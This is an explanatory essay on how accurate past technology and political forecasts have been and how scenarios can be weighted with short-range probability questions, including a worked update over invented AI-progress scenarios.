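Kahn told his critics that a scenario was not a predictive device. But *The Year 2000*, his 1967 book with Wiener, also listed 100 technical innovations that they called "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". The items share one deadline, so they are easier to grade than the book's scenarios. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight people with scientific and industrial backgrounds independently rated every item. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant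 "not yet", and a 5 meant that the rater wondered what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 items averaged 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later graded the list alone and found that 49% had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% had come close.

About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, while no other field did better than 50%. The best-rated items included business computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. Albright asked whether Moore's Law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, had made computing more predictable. If so, that is encouraging for forecasts of computing power in AI scenarios, but less so for the scenarios' other predictions.

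Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. This could mean several things, but Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, interpreted it using a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range allows probabilities as high as 83%, so the main list should have been above 83%. If they gave each of the 100 items a 92% chance and 45 came true, their average squared error was 0.45 × 0.08² + 0.55 × 0.92², or about 0.47. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser also noted that nobody had asked other experts about the same innovations in 1967, so it is hard to tell whether a 45% success rate was good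 for the time.

### Whether, when and with what effects

Kahn and Wiener's hit rate was fairly normal. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared half a century of Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Technical experts did little better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. After the first few chapters, a scenario like *AI 2027* is mostly about effects, so readers should expect the later chapters to be less accurate, even if the forecasts of AI's abilities turn out to be right. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario had the same weakness.

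In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye and colleagues (2013) found that experts were best at predicting whether an event would happen and quantitative methods were best at predicting when. This suggests letting experts choose a scenario's events and using measured trends to date them. The forecasts were as likely to put an event too late as too early, so forecasters' recent tendency to underestimate AI doesn't hold for technology in general.

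Older forecasts provide little evidence beyond this. In *How feasible is long range forecasting*, Muehlhauser complained that most were too vague to grade, that the facts needed to check the precise ones could be hard to find, and that forecasters rarely gave a probability. A better test would use questions fixed in advance and teach scenario thinking to a randomly chosen group of participants.

### Training in scenarios or in probability

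Such a test took place in a forecasting tournament on world politics that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011. Five university groups competed, and the winner, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own volunteers. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014) describe the first two years in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*.

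In the first year they randomly assigned each forecaster to a course on scenarios, a course on probability, or no training. Both courses took about 45 minutes. The scenario course taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees and avoid predicting too much change. It also warned them not to give competing outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, the mistake Tetlock's experts had made about Canada. The probability course taught people to start from how often similar things had happened before, average several sources, extend trends and watch for overconfidence. Almost 1,600 people then answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They worked alone, alone but able to see other people's forecasts, or in teams.

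Mellers and colleagues used a version of the Brier score that adds up the squared errors for all possible answers. Zero is a perfect score, 2 is the worst, and answering 50% to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. The next table shows the simple average of the first-year scores across the three ways of working, for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Training | Forecasts from the first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
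|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenarios | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, scenario training was better than none (p < 0.001), and probability training was better than scenario training (p = 0.026). In the table, nearly all the benefit of scenario training comes in the first week, when it was about 70% as large as the benefit of probability training. Perhaps imagining more futures helps most when there is little news to go on. That would help writers of long-range scenarios, who have little news about the later periods they describe, but the differences are small and could partly be noise.

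The team dropped the scenario course in the second year and kept the probability course, which helped again. It later merged the two, as Kokotajlo (2019) explained in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The merged course taught several principles, and forecasters could tag their explanations with the ones they had used. Only comparison with similar past cases was associated with significantly better forecasts. Writing two years before *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo described storytelling as imagining a detailed future, adjusting it to make it more plausible, and then assigning a probability based on how plausible it seems. He thought the method was "unpromising" by itself.

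This experiment is the best available evidence on scenario thinking, but it tested a short course rather than a year spent writing a scenario. The average question was open for 102 days, so the experiment also can't show whether either kind of training improves forecasts five years ahead.

### Forecasts for 25 years ahead

Tetlock collected much longer forecasts in 1988 and 1997, as a sideline to *Expert Political Judgment*. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), after the last deadline passed in 2022. The forecasters had judged how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also judged whether borders would change or regions would secede. Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997.

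| Subject | Cases that changed within 25 years | Specialists' average error | Other forecasters' average error | Increase in error per year of range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status | 5 of 42 | 0.034 | 0.057 | 0.002 |
| Borders and secession | 9 of 40 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.005 |

These are squared errors, averaged over all three ranges, on a scale where answering 50% scores 0.25. Low errors are easier to get when change is rare, but at 10 and 25 years the nuclear specialists clearly beat a rule that always forecast the true frequency of change, which nobody could have known beforehand. On borders, specialists and non-specialists both beat the same kind of rule, but the specialists had no advantage.

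So some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly and have known causes to give forecasters a "sporting chance", which makes the result less relevant to AI. The difference between nuclear proliferation and border changes may be more relevant. A nuclear weapon takes years of work in facilities that specialists know how to look for, whereas a border can move because of one war or one political decision. Chip factories and data centres are more like nuclear weapons in this respect, and a treaty between the United States and China is more like a border change.

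The study was small, and its forecasters answered quickly on a scale with nothing between 0% and 10%, so 65% of their answers were zero. The grades also depend on a few events that could have gone differently. The specialists' lead would have been larger if Iran had acquired a nuclear weapon by 2022, and it would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

### Clusters of short questions

In *A Better Crystal Ball*, first published in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2020, Scoblic and Tetlock (2021) proposed using scenarios for the long range and probabilities for the short range. They thought neither method gave policymakers enough guidance on its own. Scenario planners tend to produce a range of futures so wide that it is hard to act on, and forecasters answer questions too narrow to settle what to do.

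Their example was RAND's four scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. Asking forecasters which one will happen isn't useful, but an analyst can look for events in the next few years that would be more likely in one scenario than in the others. The analyst then turns each event into a question precise enough that a clairvoyant could answer it without asking what it meant, and forecasters give probabilities for this cluster of questions. If most of the probabilities move towards what one would expect in a Triumphant China, policymakers can start adjusting before any of the events has happened.

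For the Triumphant China scenario, Scoblic and Tetlock suggested asking whether China would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, at the end of 2020, and whether China's economy would grow by more than 10% in 2023. Neither happened, but this is almost no evidence against the scenario, because both events were very unlikely even if it was coming true. As with single milestones, a question is useful only if its probability differs clearly between scenarios, and the easiest way to check is to write those probabilities down.

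A precise question can also fail to capture what the analyst wants to know. *Future Indices*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, calls this the gap between what we can measure and what we want to measure. For example, "tension between the United States and China" has no official value, so an analyst has to pick several proxies, each of which can change for unrelated reasons.

### Integrated Strategic Forecasting

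In 2026 RAND and the forecasting site Metaculus published a fuller procedure, which they call Integrated Strategic Forecasting. It needs project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the officials who will use the results, and has five steps:

1. Agree on the topic, the aims, the time span and who the results are for.
2. Write the scenarios and break them down. The team first identifies drivers, the large forces that make one scenario diverge from another, then smaller drivers within them, and then signals, the observable events that would reveal which way a driver is going. It turns the signals into questions and keeps those with the most value of information, meaning the ones whose answers are both uncertain and important to the decision.
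3. Arrange the questions on a map that connects each one to its signal and driver, and decide which to ask first.
4. Feed the forecasters' probabilities and reasons back into the scenarios. If a question resolves in a way that contradicts a main assumption, the team looks again at the scenarios and at how it broke them down.
5. Brief the policymakers on the revised scenarios and repeat the process, in time with their planning cycle.

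In *Introducing Radiant, a networked forecasting tool for strategic decision-makers*, Metaculus describes the Radiant app as a way to analyse the relationships among many forecasts. One published example maps how AI will change now that people can install agents as desktop software. A branch of a map like this might start with trust in agents as a driver and include security failures as a smaller driver within it. A signal would be large companies restricting what agents can do on staff computers. The question could then be whether at least three of the 50 largest American companies will publicly announce such a restriction by 31 March 2027.

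The second step is the most valuable addition, because it requires the team to explain why a question belongs in the cluster. The fourth is less precise because it doesn't specify how much a given answer should affect the scenarios, and a team that decides this afterwards can keep defending its favourite scenario for a long time. The process also depends on an organisation that will keep repeating it, and RAND has since closed the programme that produced this work, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, which had several thousand forecasters.

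### A worked example

Probabilities can make the fourth step precise. Suppose in December 2026 a team has three scenarios for the next two years. In Fast, AI takes over most AI research during 2027. In Steady, it keeps improving at about its 2025 rate. In Paced, companies or governments deliberately slow it down. The team gives the scenarios weights of 40%, 35% and 25%, and chooses four questions that will resolve by 31 March 2027. For each question, it writes down how likely a "yes" would be under each scenario. All the numbers are invented.

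| | Fast | Steady | Paced | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight in December** | **40%** | **35%** | **25%** | |
| The leading AI company announces annualised revenue above $100 billion | 60% | 30% | 40% | Yes |
| METR reports progress at a company at 2.5 times its old rate or more | 40% | 5% | 15% | No |
| Two leading companies each postpone a big training run by three months or more | 10% | 10% | 50% | Yes |
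| A house of Congress passes a bill that lets the government block risky training | 10% | 5% | 30% | No |
| **Weight in April** | **25%** | **18%** | **57%** | |

The team calculates the new weights by multiplying each scenario's old weight by the probability of each actual answer under that scenario. If the answer was "no", that probability is one minus the figure in the table.

- Fast: 0.40 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.0130
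- Steady: 0.35 × 0.30 × 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.0095
- Paced: 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.0298

The three results add up to 0.0522, and dividing each by that total gives the weights for April. Nearly all the change comes from the question about postponed training runs. Without it, Paced would have fallen to 21%.

Scoblic and Tetlock wanted policymakers to learn from the forecasts before the answers arrive, but this is hard. The team's own figures imply a 20% chance that two companies postpone a run (0.40 × 10% + 0.35 × 10% + 0.25 × 50%). Suppose an outside panel puts it at 35%. If the panel has heard that two companies are considering delays, the team should work out what each answer would imply and average the results. Going by this question alone, Paced would have a weight of 62.5% after a "yes" and 15.6% after a "no", so its weight should rise from 25% to about 32% (0.35 × 62.5%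 + 0.65 × 15.6%). But the panel may instead agree with every figure in that row and think a slowdown is more likely. Its 35% then implies a weight of 62.5% for Paced even before the question is answered. The same forecast can therefore imply a small or a very large change in the weight, and the team can't tell which without reading the panel's reasons.

The team should also avoid counting the news twice. If it raises Paced to 32% because of the rumour and then applies the full update when the companies announce their delays, it ends up at 70% instead of 62.5%. Recalculating from the December weights each time is safer.

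### Where the weights go wrong

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, within each scenario, the answer to one question doesn't affect the chances of another. Suppose the team had asked about OpenAI and Anthropic separately, with a 50% chance of a delay for each company in Paced and 10% in the other two scenarios. Two delays would raise the probability of Paced from 25% to 89%. But if one company always follows the other, the second delay adds no information, and the probability should rise only to 62.5%. Scoblic and Tetlock recommended varied questions for this reason and compared them to a diversified set of investments. Variety helps, but a single METR report can still change many of the answers at once, as it can with timelines.

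The weights also always add up to 100%, even if none of the scenarios is close to the truth. Suppose all four answers had been "yes", because AI was speeding up and politicians and companies were reacting to it at the same time. The calculation would give Paced about 70%, although the three scenarios together had given this set of answers only a 0.3% chance. Adding a fourth option called "something else" partly fixes this. If the team gives it a starting weight of 10% and assumes that each question has a 50% chance of a "yes" under it, four "yes" answers raise its weight to 68%. The team would then know that it needs to write a new scenario.

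The most serious problem is the gap between next quarter's answers and the future the policymaker cares about. Scoblic and Tetlock accepted that even the best forecasters come closer to guessing when events are three to five years away. The clusters are meant to avoid such questions, but they don't avoid them completely, because someone still has to judge how likely a postponed training run would be in a world heading for a lasting slowdown. If companies postpone runs in the spring and catch up in the autumn, the team will have been wrong about the scenario even though the forecasters answered every question correctly.

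AI has made the short-range part much easier. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI agents held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's summer tournament in August, a year after he had thought they couldn't compete with the best people. A team could now ask hundreds of questions a week. But asking more questions won't cancel an error that all the forecasters share. According to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. It solved one in September. Forecasters who underestimate AI in this way would keep giving too little weight to Fast, however many questions they answered.

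The figures inside the table are conditional forecasts. AI did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year ago, and people may not be good at them either. Real events are a poor test because the 50% in the Paced column, for instance, can be checked only if that future arrives, and then only once. The institute is therefore trying a strategy game called *Freeciv*, as Alexander describes. Researchers can load a saved game, change one thing and play on as many times as they like to see how often each result follows. The real world is harder to forecast than a game, but the institute can at least measure how much accuracy an AI loses when it moves from ordinary questions to conditional ones.
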